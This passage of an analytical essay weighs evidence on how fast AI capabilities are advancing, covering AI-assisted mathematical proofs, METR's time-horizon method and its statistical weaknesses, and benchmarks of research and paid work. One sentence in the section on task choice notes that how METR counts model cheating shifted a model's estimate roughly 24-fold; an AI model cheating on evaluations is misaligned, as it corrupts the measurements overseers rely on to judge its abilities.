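A prediction also needs a rule for interpreting a missed date. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that very fast progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then. Models hadn't reached it, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks by about March 2026. The eight-hour mark was therefore a sound test of the speed of progress in 2025, but missing it was little evidence of whether models would eventually reach it.

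Forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected slower advances. AI company leaders were mostly the exception, and someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well. If OpenAI builds its automated researcher three months late, that should count as very different evidence from having none by 2033.

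### Where the two sides predict different results

Some developments can't settle the dispute because both sides expect them. Ruthenis thought demand for junior programmers would fall whether AI replaced them or just made senior programmers more productive. Higher scores on checkable tests are also compatible with both views.

The markers below should separate the two sides better. The thresholds are judgements, and both sides would have to accept them before seeing the results. The skeptics disagree among themselves. Narayanan, for example, could accept that models will win the blind comparison of briefs and still expect people to receive most of the money spent on legal work.

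| Marker | If models are coming to do most intellectual work | If the skeptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections a model needs in its sixth month in a job, compared with its first | Far fewer, without special training by the developer | About as many, unless the developer trains it for that job |
| Work in a field for which labs have built no training environments | Nearly as good as in fields they train on | Much worse until someone builds the environments |
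| The signing partner's blind choice between briefs for new appeals | The model's brief wins at least half the time, with under an hour of human help | The lawyer's brief usually wins, or the model needs many hours of help |
| Engineering at leading AI companies at the end of 2028 | Scientists can lead teams of AIs without engineers | Engineers still have to keep long projects on track |
| Research questions at OpenAI in March 2028 | Models choose most of them, and people rarely overrule the choice | People choose most of them, even if agents do nearly all the coding |
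| Companies that replaced most of their office staff with AI three years earlier | They match or beat rivals that kept their staff | They have lost business to those rivals or hired people again |
| Clients' spending on legal work in 2030 | More than half pays for work by models | Well under half does |

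## Reading the evidence from tasks with checkable answers

Nobody can score several of those markers before 2028. As of December 2026, the most striking results came from mathematics and software, where a program can check the answer. How much they show about other work depends on who chose the problems, how much people helped, and how researchers measure progress.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

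The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof written in 17 million lines of Lean. He posted a four-page note but no conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes him as a serious number theorist, a junior fellow at Harvard who now works at Anthropic.

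People chose this problem, and Claude failed the first time Anthropic asked it to attempt the hypothesis. That attempt did produce a smaller new result that nobody had asked for, which Anthropic published in August. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it, and Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, did. In a remark Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he guided the approach to the full proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A specialist therefore steered at least part of the work, so we can't tell from the proof whether Claude would have found it without him.

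A proof checker guarantees every step of a proof once people have confirmed the statement and the axioms. Nobody therefore had to read the whole proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which would take one person more than eight working years at 1,000 lines an hour. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly, dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

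Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also checked a generalized version of the hypothesis, which the same code proves.

On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length, which passed the same kinds of check. An explanation that people can follow is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page working draft of November 22, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and Lean doesn't measure this. If Lean were the only verifier, training would give the same reward to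 the 17-million-line proof, the short one and a clear one.

### Results in complexity theory and fluid dynamics

Complexity theory studies how many steps a problem requires. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant raised one of its central questions, which concerns two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are sums of enormously many terms, but there is a shortcut for computing the determinant. A computer can find the determinant of a 100 × 100 matrix in about a million operations, while the best known methods for the permanent need more than 10³⁰.

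The conjecture VP ≠ VNP implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that no method using only additions and multiplications can keep the number of operations below a fixed power of the matrix's size. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the conjecture on November 23, 2026, both with Lean versions. Lance Fortnow, also a complexity theorist, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The description "AI-written" does not specify how much people guided the search.

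In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two assumptions that researchers had long used to argue that other problems can't be solved much faster. Simple methods take about n² steps to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero (3SUM), and about n³ steps to find the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network (APSP). The assumptions were that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026) lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

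The practical gain is tiny, since the lower exponent would save less than 2% of the steps for a billion numbers, even if each step took no longer than before. The result matters because it removes the support for many other claims. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. They had to understand the argument to do that, which is a different kind of check from running Lean.

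OpenAI had announced another major result in September, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. It formulated the result fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem, which built on a research program that two other mathematicians had started.

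| Result | Source of the problem | Who did the work | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, 1859 | Alpöge guided the approach, and Claude took over towards the end | Lean and several independent checkers |
| VP ≠ VNP | Valiant, late 1970s | AI at Anthropic and at OpenAI wrote separate proofs | Lean versions of both |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Assumptions theorists had long relied on | An Anthropic model wrote the proof, and two experts improved it | The two experts |
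| Navier–Stokes | A famous prize problem | OpenAI | Lean |

In every case, people had posed the problem and agreed that it was important long before a model solved it. The results therefore provide a lot of evidence about how well models solve problems but little about how well they choose them. Claude's by-product from the failed attempt is a small exception, because Claude recognized that it was worth writing up.

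The results also don't show how often models succeed. Companies announce the problems their models solve, but rarely list the ones the models tried and failed to solve. This hardly matters for mathematics, because failed attempts don't make a later proof any less valid.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Measuring how often models succeed requires a fixed set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizons, the best-known attempt to measure this for software. METR pays skilled professionals, typically about four per task, to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Models then attempt the same tasks several times, and a program scores the results.

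For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of completing it. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, α is higher for more capable models, and β determines how quickly the odds fall each time the task length doubles. At p = 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so

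time horizon = 2^(α/β)

Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and β is 0.69, so doubling the length of a task halves the model's odds of success.

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 48 to 1 | 98% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 32 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model is far from able to replace someone for a working day. In a note on the method's limits, one of the main authors at METR points out that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. On this curve, the model reaches that rate only on tasks that take people ten minutes or less. Even that figure would be unreliable, because measuring success rates of 99% would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster.

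### Tenfold growth in a year

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. In March 2025, it found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The yearly growth follows from the doubling time:

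2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10, compared with 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

The horizons of individual models imply a similar doubling time. METR estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at about one hour. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, or about one every four months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. That slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026. This doesn't refute Ord's similar argument about the cost of reinforcement learning, because the horizons don't show how much the developers spent to keep up the pace.

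### How far the numbers can be trusted

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. Much of the uncertainty comes from the human times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used an expert's estimate instead of measured times for 29% of its 228 earlier tasks. The problem is worse for long tasks, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of its measurements.

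ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for these problems.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty about human times | Margins of error on horizons widen by 14% |
| Include people's failed attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Shift all human times by the typical difference between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
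| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

If the factor of 2.3 applied to the latest models, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole trend up or down without changing the doubling time. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. A 10% error in the doubling time would put yearly growth between eightfold and thirteenfold.

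An error that affects only the long tasks could change the slope. If METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks that appear in both versions, so the two can't fully confirm each other. The way METR counts cheating can matter even more, and it changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of about 24.

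Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal proportional increases in horizon mean equal progress. In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, which was almost flat between two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes was hardly more difficult for models than one that takes five. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

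This changes the estimates much more for models of GPT-4's generation than for the strongest models, where the methods give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results almost reproduced METR's chart. They mostly warn about the future, because difficulty might rise more steeply, or hardly at all, for tasks longer than those in the data. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, similarly finds that four reasonable models of the trend fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts.

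In Nguyen and Fithian's data, a model's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. That figure would be about 60% if each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the formula. A 50% success rate at a given task length therefore largely reflects a mix of tasks the model nearly always completes and tasks it nearly always fails.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

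According to METR's note on the limits of the method, horizons are fairly similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Within a single field, horizons also depend on the benchmark. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that benchmark, not as general properties of the models.

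At tenfold growth a year, a horizon 40 to 100 times lower is 1.6 to 2 years behind. If the lagging field improves at the same rate, the gap could be a delay rather than a limit. The near-perfect scores on browser-based office work in December 2026 are consistent with a delay. But labs had been buying environments to train those skills, so computer use could have caught up without carry-over from programming.

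Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a similar gap between benchmarks and real research work. He used a separate index of model capabilities to estimate, on METR's scale, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and compared these estimates with the equivalent figures for work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed that size, performance on real work would again trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half. But Naam reports that OpenAI's gap widened between June and October, which would mean that performance on real work is also improving more slowly. Four months is a short period, though, and employees may have given agents harder tasks as the models improved.

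### What a skeptic of carry-over can accept

Someone who doubts that gains carry over to open-ended work can accept all of these results. A program can score both the proofs and METR's software tasks, so developers can train on similar ones. METR's note makes the same point about its own benchmark, saying that its tasks would have to be more realistic than the environments labs train on to avoid overestimating real-world performance, and that this is hard to achieve. The tasks are also self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. The November update itself found models weaker on tasks that require judgement.

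The results refute some skeptical predictions, including Ruthenis's view that models can only solve problems close to those in their training data. The Riemann proof uses published results, as human proofs do, but it was already strong evidence against this view. With VP ≠ VNP and 3SUM as well, it can't be dismissed as a single lucky case.

He also expected reports of AI innovating by itself to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. In mathematics, the independent checks rule out misleading reports, and cherry-picking doesn't make a proof less valid. He could still point out that Alpöge guided Claude, so it didn't innovate entirely by itself.

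His expectation that AI would lose track of long, complex projects looks much weaker too, since few projects are longer or more complex than a 17-million-line proof. But Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model working in it can find many of its mistakes by running the checker. A model that spends six months on a company's strategy gets no such signal, and might build on an early mistake for weeks.

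None of these results tests Ruthenis's central prediction, that reinforcement learning wouldn't generalize much beyond work that is easy to check, or Reed's claim that developers mostly have to teach skills one at a time. But Ruthenis had said that if longer reasoning solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might fail too. Although models haven't solved all of mathematics, they have come much closer than he expected, so by his own reasoning he should now be less confident about the rest.

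## Reading the evidence from research judgement and paid work

Lean can verify a proof of 17 million lines, but it can't determine which theorem a mathematician should attempt next. Programs also can't reliably determine which experiment a laboratory should run, or whether a freelance designer's drawings are worth paying for. Somebody has to grade such work, and the results depend heavily on who grades it and which work they look at.

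### METR's judgement tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update on METR's latest time horizons that also covered tasks requiring judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, which is the kind of work METR does. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

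METR also rates models' performance on these design tasks against a bar. Newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So a design can presumably clear the bar without being one a researcher would want to use.

The two measures are consistent if quality is rising but still below the threshold for usefulness. If a design must score 7 out of 10 to be useful, models could improve from 2 to 6 in a year without producing a useful one. A count of zero is also imprecise. If the researchers had read 20 designs, for example, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 14%.

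METR's staff are well placed to grade this task because they know what a good evaluation looks like and would waste their own time by running a bad one. But experts also reject a lot of human work. In METR's earlier study of software patches, maintainers approved only 68% of human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The result of zero for models is therefore most informative when compared with the share of human designs that the same staff would find useful.

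In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a set of rated arguments, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026). People who rate arguments disagree with each other, so models should be judged against how well people do rather than against perfect agreement with any one rater.

This second result matters for reward design because a model judge has to score arguments when a developer trains a policy to write essays. Supporters of training on open-ended work expect judges to improve along with the models they train. If model judges are still worse than people at telling good arguments from bad ones, a policy trained against them will learn some of their mistakes.

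METR (2026) saw a similar weakness within a single model in June. It tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. Choosing a measure of success is close to the problem a developer faces when writing a reward, and a researcher who picks the wrong measure can do every later step well and still learn nothing of interest.

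METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. For the next generation, METR (2026) used Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. By late September, it had also examined Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on checkable tasks but still unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully (METR, 2026).

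Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. For example, if the staff's idea of a useful design changes as the field advances, next year's ratings won't be comparable with this year's.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

Judgement tasks written for a test may not resemble the work that researchers hand over to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed employees' research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two of these groups.

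| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these into a rough time horizon, but the line is drawn through only two points, so the result is an illustration rather than a measurement. If 2.8 hours stands for the first group and 5.7 for the second, the agents' horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. This horizon is far below the 27 hours METR measured for public models, and it grew more slowly than theirs.

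The gap is wider at higher success rates. Naam's comparison implies that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His equivalent estimate from benchmarks is nearly 27 hours for the best models of early September.

Success also varied by type of task. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Checkability alone doesn't explain the gap. Engineers can measure whether serving code is fast and gives the right output, so by Wei's conditions it should be among the easier things to train. But serving code has to fit into a large existing system, where a mistake in one part can cause trouble in another, while monitoring a run is closer to watching for known warning signs.

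The rise from 23% to 46% is harder to interpret than a benchmark score because the tasks weren't fixed. Suppose agents always complete 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If employees learned which tasks suit the agents and raised the share of easy ones from 5% to 43%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% even if the models hadn't improved. Employees who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress. A change in the mix of tasks could explain part of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, given how much models improved on fixed tests over the same months.

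Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among the researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. A company that spends far less shouldn't expect the same results from the same models.

### Human help at Google and mistakes at Anthropic

Google DeepMind published less dramatic results in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

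Google's 12% of changes made without human help shouldn't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46% of tasks, because Google counted changes to code and OpenAI counted research tasks of a certain length. Google's figure also leaves out how much help the other changes needed. Suppose AI makes 100 changes that would each have taken an engineer an hour, and 88 of them need human guidance. If each of those 88 needed two minutes of guidance, people would spend about three hours on work that used to take 100. If each needed 40 minutes, they would spend about 59 hours. The 12% figure is therefore consistent with either a near-total change in how engineers work or a fairly modest one.

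Anthropic tested whether its models could choose the next step in a research project, which measures direction more than execution. The models' scores ranged from 51% to 64%. This ability is close to what people mean by research taste, which Anthropic says current methods may or may not produce.

Anthropic selected cases in which a researcher had made a mistake. These cases help show whether a model could give a useful second opinion, since that is when a researcher needs one, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if the model ran the project.

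Suppose a researcher makes 100 decisions and gets 90 right. A model that chooses well in 64% of the ten bad cases would fix about six mistakes. If it also went wrong in one in ten of the other 90 cases, it would add nine. The project would be worse off with the model in charge, even though the model did better than the researcher overall on a test of the ten bad cases. Only a test that included a random sample of the researcher's good decisions could reveal this.

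A researcher could still gain a lot from the same model by asking for its opinion and ignoring the bad suggestions. The researcher would have to recognize which ones are bad, so the system would still include human judgement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company can use AI heavily without getting better results. METR therefore tried to measure whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress as a whole. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the question between August and October 2026. The team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

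The main published measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The team found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on it at about twice the earlier pace. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more at first.

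The factor of two is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Mowshowitz points out that, based on the public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. A single jump can look like acceleration over a short period. If a score normally rises by 10 points a year and one new method adds another 10, progress doubles that year but may return to 10 points the next. The newer, unreleased models make this explanation less convincing.

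Readers can't check most of the argument in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say where they depended on something it couldn't publish.

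The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Outsiders can compare the claim about pace with public benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI were redacted. Mowshowitz adds that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, so outsiders can't examine why the team expects none of them to stop further acceleration. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. By contrast, anyone with a computer could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Anthropic.

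Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. She calculated in two steps how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the company's overall pace.

Capability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If each had contributed one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two to four while computing power still contributed one would require methods to improve three times as fast. If methods had contributed twice as much as computing power, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

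Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for their experiments. If the two matter equally in the simple model that economists call Cobb–Douglas, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' effort:

required speed-up of research labor = (speed-up in finding better methods)²

This gives a factor of four to nine. Cotra raised it to about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up from internal models at about 12.

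The match is less reassuring than it looks, because the answer is sensitive to the exponent in the formula, which is an assumption. If labor had a weight of 0.7 instead of Cotra's 0.5, a 2.5-fold speed-up in finding methods would require researchers to be 3.7 times as fast, rather than 6.3 times. The self-reports are also weak evidence. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's agents are far more capable, so the programmers may well be faster now, but people's estimates of their own speed haven't necessarily become more accurate.

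The assessment matters mainly for the argument that automated AI research will supply whatever models still lack. It supports the claim that AI already contributes a lot on tasks with clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, but did not mention the limit to such tasks. A laboratory could double its pace on benchmarks while its people still chose every research direction, as they do in the second of Anthropic's three futures.

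### Two tests of paid work

Research at AI companies is unusual work, done by people who know well what the models can do. Two benchmarks instead use work from the wider economy and have people grade it.

OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task involves producing work such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing plan, and comes with the files needed to do it. Other professionals compare the model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported a figure of about 71% for its GPT-5.2 model.

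The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, published in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

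Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither figure describes what they can do in December 2026. Comparing them is still useful because the first results came out within about a month of each other and differed by a factor of almost 20.

Task length explains only part of this. GDPval tasks took people about seven hours on average, while the freelance projects took about 29, which is roughly two doublings. On the example curve for METR's horizons, where each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, a model with a 50% chance at seven hours would still have about a 20% chance at 29.

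The kind of work accounts for more of the difference. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models produce fairly easily. Many of the freelance projects end in video, sound or three-dimensional models, and agents often delivered unfinished work or files that wouldn't open, which a client can't use. A professional comparing two memos is much less likely to encounter either problem.

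The standards also differ. GDPval's headline figure counts a tie as a success. A model that wins 45% of comparisons and ties 26% scores 71%, even though the graders preferred its work less than half the time. It would fail the stricter rule for blind comparisons, which counts only wins. The Remote Labor Index requires work complete enough for a client to accept, but the work doesn't have to be better than the freelancer's.

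Neither benchmark covers a whole job. In GDPval, a professional has already defined the task and gathered the files. The freelance projects come with a client's brief, and an agent doesn't have to find clients or talk them out of a bad idea. High scores on both would be good evidence that models can finish commissioned work, but weaker evidence that they could run a business that does such work.

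### Why the results disagree

Most of the disagreement between these results disappears when their measurements are compared. Without that comparison, someone could use the results to argue either that models do nearly three quarters of professional work as well as experts or that they can't produce one useful research idea.

| Measurement | Who chose the work | Treatment of human help | Who judged success |
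|---|---|---|---|
| METR's design task | METR | Models write the designs | METR's researchers |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Employees, as part of their jobs | A task that needs help doesn't count | OpenAI |
| Google's code changes | Employees, as part of their jobs | Any steering or contribution counts as help | Google |
| GDPval | Experienced professionals | None after the brief | Other professionals, without knowing the author |
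| Remote Labor Index | Clients who had paid for the work | None after the brief | Human evaluators |

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Labs have targeted these fields, and a program can check the answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, didn't show this acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on WeirdML's setup, which gives models no outside tools, though there was also too little earlier data to detect a change reliably. An index built mostly from programming and mathematics will therefore show more acceleration than one built from evaluation designs or freelance projects, even if both are accurate.

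OpenAI found the same pattern in its own data. Its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about what this gap means. Skeptics see it as evidence that benchmark gains don't carry over to real work. Supporters can point out that the success rate on employees' tasks doubled in seven months, so performance on real work may be improving with a delay. The figures so far are consistent with both views.

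The same model can appear more or less capable depending on how a person steers it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. METR assigned the models at random and gave each participant eight hours to work. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

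Everyone had the same task, so nobody could improve the result by choosing work that suited the AI. But a person guided the model throughout, and the goal was a running time that a computer can measure. The pilot shows that a better model helps people more on work of this kind. It doesn't show how either model would have done alone, or how much faster people worked with AI than without it. A company could truthfully report both a large speed-up for its researchers and a low rate of tasks finished unaided.

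The graders applied different standards. METR's staff wanted evaluations they would use, GDPval's professionals judged which of two pieces of work was better, and the evaluators of the freelance projects considered whether a client would accept the result. A report could win a comparison against a poor rival and still be useless.

Finally, the companies that build the models produced much of this evidence. Anthropic could review and edit the text of METR's September evaluation of Opus 5.5, although METR wrote the first draft and signed off on the final one. Anthropic also had money at stake. Before it sold shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, reading METR's assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it.

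A fast pace can attract investors, but also regulators and critics, so the company has reasons both to exaggerate its pace and to play it down. Naam considers Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company making such a claim, and wants it to publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Until it does, the most credible company figures are those that benefit the company little. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a 25% success rate on code that its own products depend on, and Google had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often its engineers have to step in.
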